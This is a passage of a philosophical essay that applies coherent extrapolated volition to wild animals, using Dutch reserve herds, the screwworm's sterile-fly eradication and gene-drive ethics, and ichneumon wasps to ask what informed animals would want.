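The Oostvaardersplassen went through both phases. All three herds grew exponentially at first, when the animals had plenty of grass and no predators. The cattle stopped increasing around 2000, the horses in 2008 and the deer in 2011. Cornelissen and colleagues note that once the horses had reached their maximum, deaths kept pace with births, as they had for the cattle for several years after 2000. The reserve is an imperfect stand-in for a savanna that has lost its lions, because people introduced the grazers and a fence kept the animals from leaving when food ran short.

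A bigger area would not have permanently changed the result. ICMO2 wanted a corridor to nearby woodland to give the animals shelter, but expected a herd with more land to grow until food limited it again. Emigration relieves a herd only while there is spare grass elsewhere.

Current policy sets a spring target of 1,100 animals and an autumn ceiling of 1,500. The difference of 400 is roughly a year's young. Since few animals now die of hunger, wardens have to shoot or move out about that many every year, taking the place of predators. They shoot deer and cattle, and they catch horses in a corral that lets them remove whole family groups.

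### Dying of hunger and dying by predator

If the number of deaths stays much the same, the herd's welfare depends on how its members live and die. ICMO2 judged that animals at the Oostvaardersplassen suffered for a shorter time before death than animals in other food-limited herds, because wardens shot many of them, but for longer than animals in herds that predators keep in check. It gave no measurements for either judgement.

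Starving probably does take much longer than being killed by a predator. Browning and Veit, who dispute that most wild lives are bad, estimate that death by predator usually takes minutes at most, while a starving deer declines over weeks. Thirty days of starvation last 4,320 times as long as a ten-minute death, so the two would be equally bad only if the average minute of being killed were 4,320 times as bad as the average minute of starving. But nobody knows how to compare the two kinds of suffering. The early weeks of hunger may not feel very bad, since grazing animals normally build up fat in summer and lose it over winter, and being eaten alive may be far worse than anything hunger involves.

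The comparison also has to include the animals that survive. Winter hunger affects nearly the whole herd. A predator kills a few animals at a time, but the others have to keep watch and may avoid good grass in dangerous places. ICMO2 rated the reserve as comparable to other natural systems on fear and chronic stress, and as better than the Veluwe, where hunters control the deer. If hunters make deer more fearful, wolves presumably do too. The shooting since 2018 may also have made the reserve's deer more fearful than they were before.

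It also matters which animals the predator takes. A wolf that kills an emaciated deer in February shortens a death that has already begun, while one that kills a healthy calf in June takes away years that calf might have had, even if another calf then eats the dead calf's share of the grass.

The evidence gives some reason to think that starving is a worse way to die than most kills by a predator. It consists of a commission's judgement and differences in how long the deaths take, and it does little to show whether hunted herds have better lives as a whole. A deer that knew all this might reasonably hold either view, which in Yudkowsky's terms means considerable spread.

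### Lowering births instead

Fertility control is the only option that reduces both births and deaths. If the herd of 1,000 has 100 young a year instead of 300, only 100 animals have to die or leave each year to keep its size stable.

ICMO2 considered fertility control and rejected it. Surgery was impractical for free-ranging animals, and hormones generally did little to slow population growth. Vaccines were more promising, and in limited trials they had reduced breeding in enclosed herds of deer, cattle and horses. The PZP vaccine makes a female's immune system attack the outer coat of her own eggs, preventing pregnancy. She needs three injections in the first year and one a year after that. Another kind of vaccine blocks the hormone that triggers ovulation.

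The commission objected mostly to the treatment's effects on the animals. Staff would have to catch a large share of the females every year, which frightens and sometimes injures them, and slow-release injections often cause abscesses. Females treated with PZP keep coming back into heat, which prolongs the breeding season and disrupts the herd's social life. The treatment could also easily cost more than €1,000 per animal per year. The reserve had about 2,200 deer older than a year in 2010, so if half were female, treating the female deer alone would have cost more than a million euros a year.

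Vaccination has gone better in a small herd whose members people can tell apart. On the Maryland part of Assateague Island, off the American east coast, the National Park Service has used the PZP vaccine on wild horses since the 1990s. Staff recognise individual mares and dart them from a distance, without having to catch them. The herd shrank slowly, partly because mares that did not go through repeated pregnancies lived longer, so fertility control cannot quickly rescue a herd that is already short of food.

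Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, a summary of an ethics paper, adds a reason to combine measures. Deer that people save from a hungry winter compete for the same scarce food the next year, so the paper's author would allow extra feeding only together with fertility control. The author also suggests trying riskier measures in fenced reserves, where mistakes are less likely to spread. Critics who think people cannot intervene successfully in nature would object to this too, but the practical limits that ICMO2 described are mainly limits of needles, darts and money. A superintelligent AI might well overcome them, for instance by putting a harmless contraceptive in the food.

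### Conflicts within the herd

The herd's members also compete with one another, though this report has so far treated them as a single party opposed to the predator. More knowledge would make some of their conflicts clearer.

When staff put out hay in a few places, the animals crowd together and fight, and strong animals keep it from the weak ones that need it most. Strong animals would favour this arrangement, while weak ones would want the hay spread widely, or want fewer competitors. Rich food can also kill a deer or cow late in winter, when the microbes in its stomach have adapted to coarse plants. If feeding becomes a habit, the herd grows until it is short of food again.

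Staatsbosbeheer now decides when to feed the cattle by scoring their body condition, where 1 is very poor and 3 is ideal. The rules require feeding when the average falls to 2, but Ottburg and colleagues report that about 15% of the cattle are already at 1 by then. On veterinary advice, staff start feeding when the average is about 2.3 to 2.5 and continue until no animal is left at 1. A collective decision based only on the herd's average condition would serve its weakest members worse.

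Shooting raises a similar problem. A thin deer in January might have a small chance of living until spring. If wardens shoot it, they spare it a probable slow death and leave more grass for the others, but they also take away that chance. An informed deer might agree to be shot if its chance of survival were one in a hundred, but probably not if it were even. The rest of the herd gains from the shooting in both cases, so its view is a poor guide to what the thin deer wants.

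The three species also compete with each other. ICMO2 expected horses and deer to push the cattle out, possibly within ten years. The cattle had declined for years while the other herds grew, but they did not disappear, and their numbers were fairly constant from 2013 until the bad winter. Birds also benefited as the herds shrank after 2018. The grassland became more varied, and the numbers of bird species and breeding pairs there rose again.

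The conflict between living animals and future young is harder to describe. Every extra calf eats grass that the present animals could use, so if they cared only about their own food, they should want fewer births. Next year's calves do not exist yet, so they are not in an extrapolation base made up of living animals and cannot object. But hinds care for the calves they have, and each may want to raise another. She could also want the herd to have fewer calves. If she would object both to missing out on a calf and to the hungry winter that too many calves bring, her volition shows what Yudkowsky calls muddle.

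She would also have to find out what she wants from breeding, as the lion would with hunting. She may want to mate, or to nurse and protect a calf, and she presumably does not know that one leads to the other. A vaccine that still lets her mate might then take away nothing she now wants. With more knowledge she might feel the loss, particularly if she had raised a calf before.

### What informed prey could agree on

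The members of an informed herd would agree strongly in wanting enough food in winter, shelter from the wind, and a short death rather than a long one if both were available at the same moment. Each would also object to being eaten by a predator, so the herd would at first seem to want predators gone without reservation.

Each surviving animal gains when predators thin out its competitors. A strong stag in a crowded reserve might be better off with wolves around, because they would mostly take calves and weaker deer and leave him more grass. The calves would object as strongly as anyone can. Coherence, as Yudkowsky defines it, requires strong agreement that strong disagreement doesn't counter, so a proposal to bring back wolves would fail that test even if it made the average death shorter.

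Prey might reach a different answer if no animal knew whether it was the stag or the calf. Each would then compare its chances of starving with its chances of being eaten, and might prefer some predators to a crowded herd with none. But extrapolation as Yudkowsky describes it gives a mind more knowledge, so each animal would still know which one it was. A deer that reasoned as if it could be any member of the herd would be applying a theory of fairness, and nothing about deer suggests that it would choose that theory over one that favoured itself and its calf.

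If the choice is only between predators and no predators, informed prey would probably want predators gone while the herd can still grow, and would disagree among themselves after that. Far more of them would support a combination of no predators, enough food and fewer births, because it lengthens the average life and removes the most common causes of a bad death. Most animals could accept it out of self-interest. The hinds would have the strongest objection, and its strength would depend on how much they want calves and how many each could still have.

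Even a herd that accepted the package would disagree about which females should breed, how large the herd should be and how much of the grass each species should get. Any answer would leave some animals worse off, and with more knowledge they would see exactly how much they lost.

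## The New World screwworm, a parasite that can be reared without a host

An informed deer herd would disagree about wolves, because the deer that survive a hunt gain from it. Very few animals gain from the New World screwworm, *Cochliomyia hominivorax*, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living mammals and birds, so its hosts should agree about it much more easily. The fly also needs its hosts less than its habits suggest, because factories have long reared its larvae without live animals.

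### What the larvae do to a host

A female screwworm finds a host by the smell of a wound. She lays 200 to 300 eggs at a time beside a cut or a natural opening such as the nose, and a tick bite is enough to attract her, according to *Clinical Overview of New World Screwworm*, a guide for doctors published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The navel of a newborn calf attracts her too. She lives for 10 to 30 days, mates only once, and may lay up to 3,000 eggs.

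The eggs hatch within a day. The larvae burrow into the wound, tearing the tissue with their mouth hooks, and feed for about a week. They drop to the ground and turn in the soil into pupae, the resting stage. An adult emerges after 7 to 54 days, depending on warmth and moisture.

Most maggots eat dead tissue, and some clean wounds, but screwworm larvae make a wound larger and deeper. The smell of the wound draws more flies. In their review of control methods, *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns*, Mastrangelo and Welch (2012) report that one batch of eggs can kill a small animal and several batches can kill a grown cow. Without treatment, death usually comes from infection, often within one or two weeks.

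An untreated screwworm infestation is close to the deadly end of Rózsa and Garay's continuum from mild infection to certain death. But unlike a parasitoid's young, the larvae do not need the host to die. They need it alive for about a week, and whether it survives after that does not affect them.

### How sterile flies shrink a population

The main method of controlling the screwworm is the sterile insect technique, which the American entomologist Edward Knipling pioneered in the 1950s. According to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026), staff at a plant in Pacora, Panama, rear huge numbers of flies and expose the pupae to gamma radiation. The dose has to be high enough to ruin the reproductive cells but low enough that the flies can still fly and mate. Such a dose exists because, as the American Nuclear Society explains, body cells resist radiation better than reproductive cells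 and can repair themselves.

Aircraft then scatter the adult flies over the infested area, and crews release them from trucks or hanging crates in places that need flies quickly. A wild female mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, none of her eggs hatch.

The technique works through proportions. Suppose an area holds *W* wild males and *S* sterile ones, and females accept both equally. The share of females that mate with a fertile male is then *W* / (*W* + *S*). If each of those females would leave *R* daughters that live to mate, the population shrinks whenever

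*S* > (*R* − 1) × *W*

If each fertile female has five daughters, sterile males must outnumber wild males by more than four to one. The table shows an imaginary population that starts with 1,000 wild females and 1,000 wild males, with 9,000 sterile males released in each generation.

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males | Females that mate with a fertile male |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 100 |
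| 2 | 500 | 9,000 | 26 |
| 3 | 132 | 9,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 9,000 | 0 |

An insecticide that killed 90% of the flies in every generation would also cut the population to 500 in the second generation, but after that it would only halve the population each generation. Sterile releases become more effective as wild flies become rarer, and so work badly against a dense population. Campaigns therefore first reduce the number of flies by treating wounds and avoiding injuries to livestock.

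The calculation assumes that no fertile flies arrive from outside. They do arrive, and this explains much of what happened next.

### From Florida to Panama and back

Knipling's method cleared the fly from the Caribbean island of Curaçao in a 1954 test. Campaigns followed in Florida in 1957 and Texas in 1962, and officials declared the United States free of the fly in 1966. But flies kept crossing from Mexico. The last locally acquired case in the American Southwest came in 1982, according to *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America*.

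The United States and Mexico therefore pushed the fly south together, and the campaign continued through Central America, reaching Panama by about 2001. Aircraft then kept releasing sterile flies over the Darien Gap, the forest between Panama and Colombia, as a permanent barrier against South American flies. *Overcoming doramectin failure*, a study of drugs for newborn calves, gives an estimated cost of $955 million for the campaign from 1960 to 1991.

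The screwworm got past the barrier once in those years, probably by some other route, and wild animals suffered most. In July 2016 people noticed terrible wounds on Key deer, an endangered subspecies of white-tailed deer found only on a few islands off Florida. A laboratory identified the larvae on 30 September, after the fly had been spreading for months. USDA's *Final Report for the APHIS Veterinary Services Response to the 2016–2017 Outbreak* (2017) lists 145 infested animals, of which 135 were Key deer. The others were pets and one raccoon, and no livestock were infested.

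Parker, Lopez and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Florida Key Deer Abundance and Recovery Following New World Screwworm Infestation* that the outbreak killed about 14% of the deer, with a range of 9% to 20%. Many of the dead were infested deer that staff had put down. Of the 135 deaths, 97 occurred in October. At least 111 of the dead were adult males, because bucks fight in the mating season and the flies laid eggs in their cuts.

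Staff and volunteers gave the deer an antiparasitic drug, and releases of sterile flies began on 11 October. WUSF, a public broadcaster in Florida, reports that about 190 million flies were released. Nobody found another infested deer after January 2017. If the outbreak had lasted until the fawns came in spring, it could have spread to mothers with birth injuries and fawns with open navels.

The barrier failed in 2023. Panama had been finding about 25 cases a year, then recorded more than 6,500 in a single year, according to Newsroom Panama's *The United States Releases Millions of Flies over Panama Every Week*. *Of cattle and humans* (Frias, Guerrero-Sanchez and Pfeiffer, 2026) links the spread to illegal cattle trafficking and to ranchers clearing forest, and adds that countries monitored livestock less closely during the coronavirus pandemic. The fly moved through Central America into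 Mexico, and on 3 June 2026 the USDA confirmed it in Texas, in the navel of a three-week-old calf (USDA, 2026).

By 29 November USDA had recorded 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). November accounted for 104 of them, compared with 36 in October. Officials classed 97 of the infestations as still active. Most of the animals were livestock or pets, and two were elk. The count probably misses many wild hosts, because most wild deer are not inspected the way ranchers inspect their cattle. USDA (2026) had meanwhile begun reopening the southern border to Mexican cattle, one port at a time.

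### What the hosts would agree on

A host that knew more would understand where the larvae in its wound came from and what they were about to do, and would have every reason to want them gone. Just as the gazelle had to consider what would happen to its herd without lions, the host has to consider what would happen to its own population without screwworms. People already decide how many cattle and pets there are, so these animals lose nothing by escaping the screwworm, because their numbers do not grow until they starve.

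The case of wild deer is less clear. Where hunger limits a herd, deer that escape the larvae may starve instead, so the gain is uncertain. Starvation takes longer than death by screwworm, which takes a week or two, but being eaten from the inside may well be worse per hour. Informed deer would probably still want the fly gone, and would also want fewer births.

A few hosts gain from the fly. After the Florida outbreak, the surviving bucks had fewer rivals for mates. But a buck who knew this would also know that he fights every autumn and could be the next to get an infested cut. The strong stag of the Oostvaardersplassen could expect wolves to take calves and weaker deer in his place. The buck could not expect the same of the screwworm, which killed mostly grown males. He would therefore have only a weak objection to eradication, while the other hosts would object strongly to the fly.

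People are hosts too, although they are seldom infested. Mastrangelo and Welch cite 241 cases among infants and elderly people in Venezuela, two of them fatal. Ranchers lose animals and money. Some people oppose eradication because they think it wrong to wipe out any species, but they object on behalf of the parasite, not its hosts. On the narrower question of whether larvae should eat living animals, the hosts come about as close to coherence as any group of this size could.

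The hosts' unanimous agreement leaves out the flies. Coherence does not depend on how many animals are on each side, so several hundred larvae in a wound would not outvote the deer they were eating. It is unclear whether a larva wants anything. But if larvae do have wants, the hosts' agreement alone cannot settle the matter, and it matters what the larvae need.

### Feeding larvae without an animal

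Biologists call the screwworm an *obligate parasite* because in nature its larvae develop only in living, warm-blooded animals. Factories that produce sterile flies rear the larvae without a live host. An early laboratory diet consisted of ground beef, blood, water and a little formalin, a preservative. Larvae at the Panama factory eat blood, milk and powdered egg. The factory can produce more than 100 million pupae a week.

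The artificial food may be worse for the larvae. According to the Florida Entomological Society, full-grown larvae weigh 90 to 120 milligrams when raised on a live host and considerably less when raised on artificial diets. The lighter larvae still become adults that fly and mate well enough for the technique to work, and an AI could presumably improve the recipe.

A lion may want to hunt as well as eat, but there is less reason to think that a screwworm larva wants more than food. A larva doesn't choose or chase its host, and nothing suggests that it gets anything from a living cow that the same nutrients wouldn't provide. It may need to burrow, but it can do that in a thick enough layer of food. No want that one could plausibly attribute to a larva involves the host's suffering.

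An AI with enough care and patience could save even the larvae already in a wound by moving them to a dish of food. Mastrangelo and Welch describe collecting larvae from livestock with forceps. Collectors usually kill them afterwards, and the CDC tells doctors to kill every one, because a larva that escapes can start a new population.

The factory diet still includes blood from cows and eggs from hens. If these animals also belong to the extrapolation base, feeding screwworms this diet raises the same problem as feeding chickens to lions. A rearing programme of the present size would use a lot of blood and egg, but a small colony would use little and could perhaps live on an animal-free substitute.

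### Breeding in the wild

If the AI only put out blood and egg for the wild flies, it would make matters worse for the deer. A lion that has eaten has less reason to hunt, but well-fed larvae become more flies. If all 3,000 eggs of one female lived and half were female, she would have 1,500 daughters and 2.25 million granddaughters, and in warm weather the second generation could be adult within about six weeks. Wild populations probably never exceed 200 females per square kilometre, according to Mastrangelo and Welch, so nearly all the young must normally die. Feeding stations would save many of them, and the extra females would look for wounds to lay their eggs in.

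Wild females might accept a substitute for the wound, since neither the smell that attracts them nor the place where they lay their eggs has to belong to a living animal. In the 1970s researchers identified ten of the chemicals that make decomposing blood attractive to the fly, and a mixture of them drew as many screwworms to traps as rotting liver did. Other researchers caught females on liver, kept them for three days and then got them to lay eggs with an artificial stimulus.

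No substitute for a living host can let the flies breed without limit. Fertile flies in the wild will eventually find a calf, so hosts can be safe only if the flies leave very few or no young outside enclosures. This conflict would remain even if an AI solved every problem of food.

It is less clear that this is an opposition between wants. A wild female that has mated with a sterile male still lays her eggs as usual, and she leaves before they would have hatched, so she does not find out that they are dead. The red deer hind that missed a calf would lose something she had wanted and might have had before. The female screwworm has no contact with her young, and it is hard to name a present want that the sterile mating frustrates. If she knew more, she could learn of the loss, but it would matter to her only if she also cared about her descendants.

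Unlike insecticide, releasing sterile males also kills no larvae and only prevents new ones from coming into existence. Like next year's calves, the larvae that never exist are outside the extrapolation base. So if eradication by sterile flies wrongs anything, it is hard to identify an individual fly as the victim.

### The case for deliberate extinction

Officials have so far tried to remove the screwworm from particular regions, but new genetic methods could remove it from the world. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its young. A *gene drive* passes an edited gene to nearly all of them, so the edit spreads through a population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Colossal Biosciences, an American biotechnology company, proposed such a drive against the screwworm in 2026, though only for the United States. Flies cross borders, so the drive might not stay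 there.

In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, a 2025 essay in *Science*, Gregory Kaebnick of the Hastings Center for Bioethics and colleagues examined whether anyone should ever cause an extinction in this way. The essay grew out of a May 2024 workshop at Arizona State University with 19 experts, including ethicists, ecologists and social scientists, according to CSIRO's *The ethics of deliberate extinction explored in Science*. The group compared the screwworm with the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, which carries malaria, and with the rats and mice that kill seabirds on islands.

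They concluded that deliberate extinction "might occasionally be acceptable, but only extremely rarely", as quoted in Texas A&M University's *Study finds ethical justification to eradicate certain harmful species* (2025). Among their conditions, the species must cause extreme suffering or death that people cannot prevent in another way, it must not be vital to its ecosystem, and the people most affected must have a real say. The project came from a suggestion that full extinction might be a line genome editing should not cross. Kaebnick summed up the group's answer as "almost, but not quite" in ASU News' *Gene editing, extinction and ethics* (2025).

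The screwworm came closest to meeting the conditions. Its ecological role appears negligible, and four members of the group write in the Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* that most of them came to support its full extinction, mainly because of the suffering it causes domestic animals. They would not have accepted economic losses as a sufficient reason, and they think people probably have a weaker duty to relieve wild animals than animals in their care. Malaria kills far more people than the screwworm does, but the group did not endorse extinction for the mosquito, because medicine can attack the malaria parasite directly and they saw no comparable alternative for the screwworm.

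Their argument is weak here because the domestic animals that moved them are the main ones with alternatives to eradication. Ranchers can inspect and treat their cattle, and KEDT reports that US regulators have cleared several medicines for dogs and cats. These remedies are imperfect, since somebody has to find a wound within days and the drug ranchers most often use for prevention seems to be losing its effect. But there is no treatment for wild deer across a continent. The condition that no alternative exists is therefore best met for the animals to whom the group thinks people owe least. An AI that gave a deer's volition the same standing as a calf's would have a stronger case for eradication than the one that persuaded the group.

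Kaebnick told ASU News that it is incredibly difficult to determine how much animal suffering would justify eradicating a fly. The group also insisted that local and Indigenous communities be able to argue against a project and influence it. Only a small panel considered the screwworm, and not all of its members agreed with the verdict. People elsewhere might weigh the same facts differently.

### Whether extinction wrongs a species

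A species has no mind, so it has no volition to extrapolate, although people often speak of what a species needs to survive as if it had a stake in the outcome. Individual screwworms may or may not want things, but the lineage that connects them wants nothing. An AI therefore could not include the lineage in the extrapolation base.

The Key deer show how far the good of a lineage can differ from that of its members. Females outnumbered adult males by almost four to one even in ordinary years, and one buck can father many fawns, so Parker and colleagues thought the subspecies could probably recover from the loss of 111 bucks. If the fly had killed 111 does instead, it would have harmed the subspecies much more, even though a buck loses as much by dying as a doe does.

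The screwworm shows the same divergence in reverse. Releasing sterile flies could end the lineage without shortening any fly's life, and a factory could preserve the lineage for centuries while sterilising nearly every fly it reared.

Those who think extinction wrongs something can accept all this. Clare Palmer, a philosopher in the *Science* group, speaks of the *intrinsic value* of a species, meaning value that does not depend on its usefulness. A thing can have value without having wants. It can be wrong to demolish a cathedral, for example. On this view, the screwworm is the result of a long history that nobody can repeat, and destroying it would be a loss even if no fly, deer or person were worse off.

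A defender of CEV can reply that the procedure already has room for such values, through the people who hold them. If species matter in themselves, people who knew more and had thought longer should be more likely to see it, and their extrapolated volitions would protect the screwworm. This reply has some force, but it depends on who is in the base. Concern for species seems to be a human value, and a calf or a deer that knew more about screwworms would have no reason to start caring about their history. Adding animals to the base therefore adds many strong objections to the fly and probably no support for its lineage, so the people who value that lineage would count for less than in a base of humans alone.

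Others worry less about whether eradication is wrong than about its consequences, and readers who commented on the Hastings Center essay warned that the effects of removing any species are hard to foresee. The fly was long absent from North and Central America, and officials there treated its return as the emergency, which is some evidence against this worry. It is weaker evidence for South America, where the fly has had no such absence. Yudkowsky's optional rule favouring objections over requests would also count against a step that nobody can undo.

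Removing the fly from the wild is a smaller step than extinction, and people could undo it as long as they kept a colony. Sterile releases depend on a breeding colony until the last wild fly has gone, so the last fertile screwworms would be in a factory, and someone would have to decide whether to keep them alive. A small colony would cost little and would satisfy many people who object to extinction, though not those who value the fly as part of wild nature. But flies could escape, and one mated female can lay thousands of eggs. A person who valued the lineage might accept a small risk of escape to preserve it, but a calf would have no reason to accept that risk.

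## Ichneumon wasps and the limits of extrapolating a parasite's wants

A screwworm larva can grow up on blood, milk and egg, and nothing suggests that it wants more than that. An ichneumon wasp seems harder to satisfy, because its young normally kill the host they feed on and the adult female spends much of her life looking for hosts.

Arbital's discussion of CEV considers whether an AI should extrapolate the volition of every sapient being (roughly, every being with human-like intelligence) it suspects exists anywhere, including on other worlds. One reason not to is that large numbers of them might have extrapolated volitions as alien as an ichneumon wasp's. Arbital makes this comparison in passing, without explaining it. The comparison makes sense only if a wasp has wants that an AI could extrapolate, and if those wants would still be alien afterwards. But the AI might find nothing to extrapolate,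 or the extrapolated wasp might be one that people would get on with quite well.

### How the wasp lives

Ichneumon wasps, the family Ichneumonidae, include more than 20,000 named species. The adults feed mostly on nectar and other sugary fluids. A female finds a host, often a caterpillar, and lays an egg in or on it through a long tube. In some species she permanently paralyses the host, and the larva eats it while it cannot move. In others the caterpillar goes on feeding and growing with the larva inside it. Such a larva typically lives on blood and fat at first and leaves the vital organs until last, because its food would spoil if the host died early. It then kills the caterpillar, spins a cocoon and comes out as an adult, long after its mother has left.

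In a letter to the American botanist Asa Gray dated 22 May 1860, Charles Darwin wrote that he could not believe a kind and all-powerful God had meant the wasps to feed inside living caterpillars, or cats to play with mice. He was inclined to think that everything resulted from designed laws, with the details left to chance. On that view nobody intended the caterpillar's suffering, and the wasp does not intend it either. She needs the caterpillar's body but gains nothing from its pain, unlike an agent who wants others to do badly.

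### Parasites that want nothing

Many parasites probably have no wants to extrapolate. The malaria parasite is a single cell without nerves. Chemical reactions at its surface account for how it enters red blood cells, and no part of it seems to treat the blood cell as a goal or to register a failure to reach one. An AI could not give it more knowledge, because it has nothing that could hold that knowledge. Any "volition" the AI reported would have as little to do with the parasite as the waving leaves of Yudkowsky's potted plant had to do with Fred.

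Here the host's volition stands unopposed. An AI that cured every deer of such parasites would override no want of the parasite's.

It is less clear whether worms want anything. Tapeworms and roundworms have simple nervous systems. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm that lives in rotting plants, has only about 300 nerve cells, yet it can learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that made it ill. So either learning is not enough to show that an animal wants something, or this worm has wants too. It may be more useful to ask what the animal would do differently if it knew more, and whether it would be better off for doing it. Neither question has an obvious answer for a tapeworm, which is fixed to the wall of an intestine and has few choices to make.

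### Learning and pain in insects

A female parasitoid wasp would do many things differently if she knew more. When entomologists let females touch traces of a suitable caterpillar while an unfamiliar smell, such as vanilla, blew past, the wasps later flew towards that smell. Entomologists have also taught wasps to connect one smell with sugar and another with hosts. Hungry wasps then tended to choose the sugar smell, and well-fed ones the host smell. A simple reflex does not explain this, because wasps with the same training chose differently depending on what they lacked. Females of many species also inspect a caterpillar before they lay, and often reject one that already contains another wasp's egg, though they are less choosy when hosts are scarce.

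This behaviour looks like the flexible pursuit of a goal, which is the structure Fred's volition had. It does not show that anything feels good or bad to the wasp. The evidence on that comes mostly from other insects. In one experiment, bumblebees chose between cool feeders and feeders hot enough to harm them. They avoided the hot feeders when the cool ones held plenty of sugar, but used them more as the sugar in the cool ones was reduced. They chose by colours they had learned to associate with each feeder, so the trade-off was made in the brain. However, insects with severe injuries often behave normally, and a locust may keep eating while a mantis eats it.

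Bees and wasps are close relatives, which gives some reason to extend the result to wasps. An AI that took this seriously would face a difficulty that did not arise with deer and screwworms. A deer is plainly more likely than a maggot to have feelings, but the ichneumon's host is an insect too, and a young one, and researchers know less about pain in caterpillars than in adult bees. If the AI dismissed the wasp's wants because the evidence was thin, it would probably have to dismiss the caterpillar's as well.

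### What information does to a wasp

Suppose the wasp wants something, and the AI extrapolates her wants only by correcting her beliefs. Her many mistakes include following a smell to a plant with no caterpillars and laying an egg in a host whose immune system will destroy it. With full information she would avoid these mistakes, but she would still look for hosts and would find more of them.

Philosophers have worked for over a century on a similar procedure for people. A *full-information account* holds that what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts and could fully imagine the lives open to her. Rosati (1995), a critic of such accounts, credits the first clear statement to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. These accounts resemble CEV's treatment of a single mind, but the philosophers were defining a person's good, while Yudkowsky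 wanted a procedure that an AI could run.

David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that wants make things good should prefer improved wants to actual ones. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out Enoch's objection, which compares wants to a watch. People keep a watch charged because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a charged watch would be no better than a flat one. Likewise, improving people's wants seems pointless unless there is a right answer, independent of anybody's wants, for the improved wants to match.

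Sobel replies that an uninformed want is, in a sense, not a want for the thing itself. He imagines a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that the marriage would fail. She wants the marriage she imagines, which she cannot have. Information makes a want respond to what its object is actually like. This is a reason to idealise wants that does not rely on any outside standard of what is good.

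The reply gives an AI a good reason to inform the wasp, but no reason to make her compassionate. She is not wrong about what a caterpillar is in the way the woman is wrong about the marriage. Sobel, following Sidgwick, wants the agent to have a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual, of what getting what she wants would be like for her. The wasp's forecast would cover searching, piercing and laying, but not the caterpillar's last days, because the wasp does not experience them.

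Information can change what someone wants for its own sake, not only how she pursues it. Sobel gives the example of a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it after one taste. A wasp that knew what every possible wasp experience was like might likewise find something she preferred to caterpillars. Some parasitoid wasps will already lay eggs in artificial capsules filled with the right fluid, and entomologists have reared a few species on artificial food. If an informed female were as content with a capsule as with a caterpillar, her conflict with the caterpillar would end without anyone having to change her values. But she might be like the lion that wants live prey and is not satisfied with a lure. We have no reason to expect that more experience would lead her to prefer the option that spares the host.

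### Where new ends could come from

The other way to extrapolate is to change the wasp's ends so that she cares what happens to the caterpillar. That concern needs a source. Fred had one in himself, since he already believed that hatred was no reason to kill. Yudkowsky insists on such a source. For him, an extrapolation has to start from the person's present self, and the volition it arrives at cannot be what changes that self.

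Several philosophers who disagree about full information share this requirement. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, reports her argument that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it appealing that a person's good should depend on something in that person, and suggests that this may help to avoid alienation, since it is unclear why anyone should take an interest in a good without such a link. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle similarly argues that the goals by which others judge the success of a life must not be completely alien to the goals of the person living it.

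An ichneumon wasp offers very little to extrapolate from. A female lives alone and never meets her young, so she has nothing like a lioness's care for other lionesses' cubs. Yudkowsky's phrase "grown up farther together" does not help an AI extrapolate the wants of an animal that grows up alone.

### A wasp that stays a wasp

If the AI adds only information, the wasp's extrapolated volition is much like her present one. Its spread is low, because a female who finds hosts more easily will predictably use them. Its distance is also short. Yudkowsky measures distance partly by whether the extrapolation proceeded by firm steps, and each step here replaces a false expectation with a true one. He also measures it by how hard the volition is to explain to its holder, but nobody can explain a volition to a wasp or a lion.

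One might object that such a volition is too strange to respect. Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that an agent's reasons come from the agent's own values, defends the possibility of agents whose values are bizarre yet consistent. Her example is Derek Parfit's man who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to her, describes one version of the case in which the man's preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the agonising operation he booked for that day. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict, and an extrapolation could use the later self's complaint.

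A man who never minded Tuesday's operation, even on the Tuesday, would have no complaint about it. The wasp is like this man. She needed a caterpillar as a larva and looks for caterpillars as an adult, and at no stage of her life does she regret either. On Street's view, an agent like this makes no error by her own standards. Philosophers who think that values can be mistaken whatever anyone wants will say that the wasp's are mistaken. But they are appealing to a standard outside the wasp, and an AI that used it would no longer be asking what the wasp wants.

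This result is the most faithful of the three to the animal, but it does not resolve the conflict. The AI has a clear account of the wasp's volition, the caterpillar would object if it could, and their volitions do not overlap unless the capsules work.

### A wasp with someone else's values

An AI could instead give the wasp compassion along with intelligence. She would then refuse to lay her eggs in caterpillars, and the opposed volitions would agree. Spread would seem low here too, but only because the same additions would produce the same kind of wasp every time. Arbital warns that extrapolated animals might have very weird preferences, and imagines them choosing a world in which they become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. An engineer who added intelligence without compassion might get a wasp like that. Across all the additions that engineers might choose, the spread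 is enormous.

The distance is also long, because no step leads from what the wasp cares about to what the reformed wasp cares about. For people, Yudkowsky offers an everyday safeguard against extrapolating too far. A helpful friend should not go beyond the point where the person would readily agree, and if the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it between friends. Yudkowsky allows that an AI needs different precautions, but a wasp cannot disagree with an argument at all, so she could not warn an extrapolator that it had gone wrong.

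The agreement would also be very weak evidence. Suppose the extrapolation base held one person and ninety-nine wasps, and the AI gave every wasp that person's concern for caterpillars. It would find that all hundred volitions agreed, but ninety-nine of them would be copies. Yudkowsky raises a related objection to weighting people's volitions by wisdom. He says that programmers who wrote their own criteria of wisdom into the search for leaders would be taking over the world by proxy.

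A defender can answer, perhaps rightly, that a kinder wasp would be good because fewer caterpillars would die slowly. But the reason is then human compassion, which an AI could act on directly, by supplying capsules or limiting the number of wasps, without claiming that the wasps had consented.

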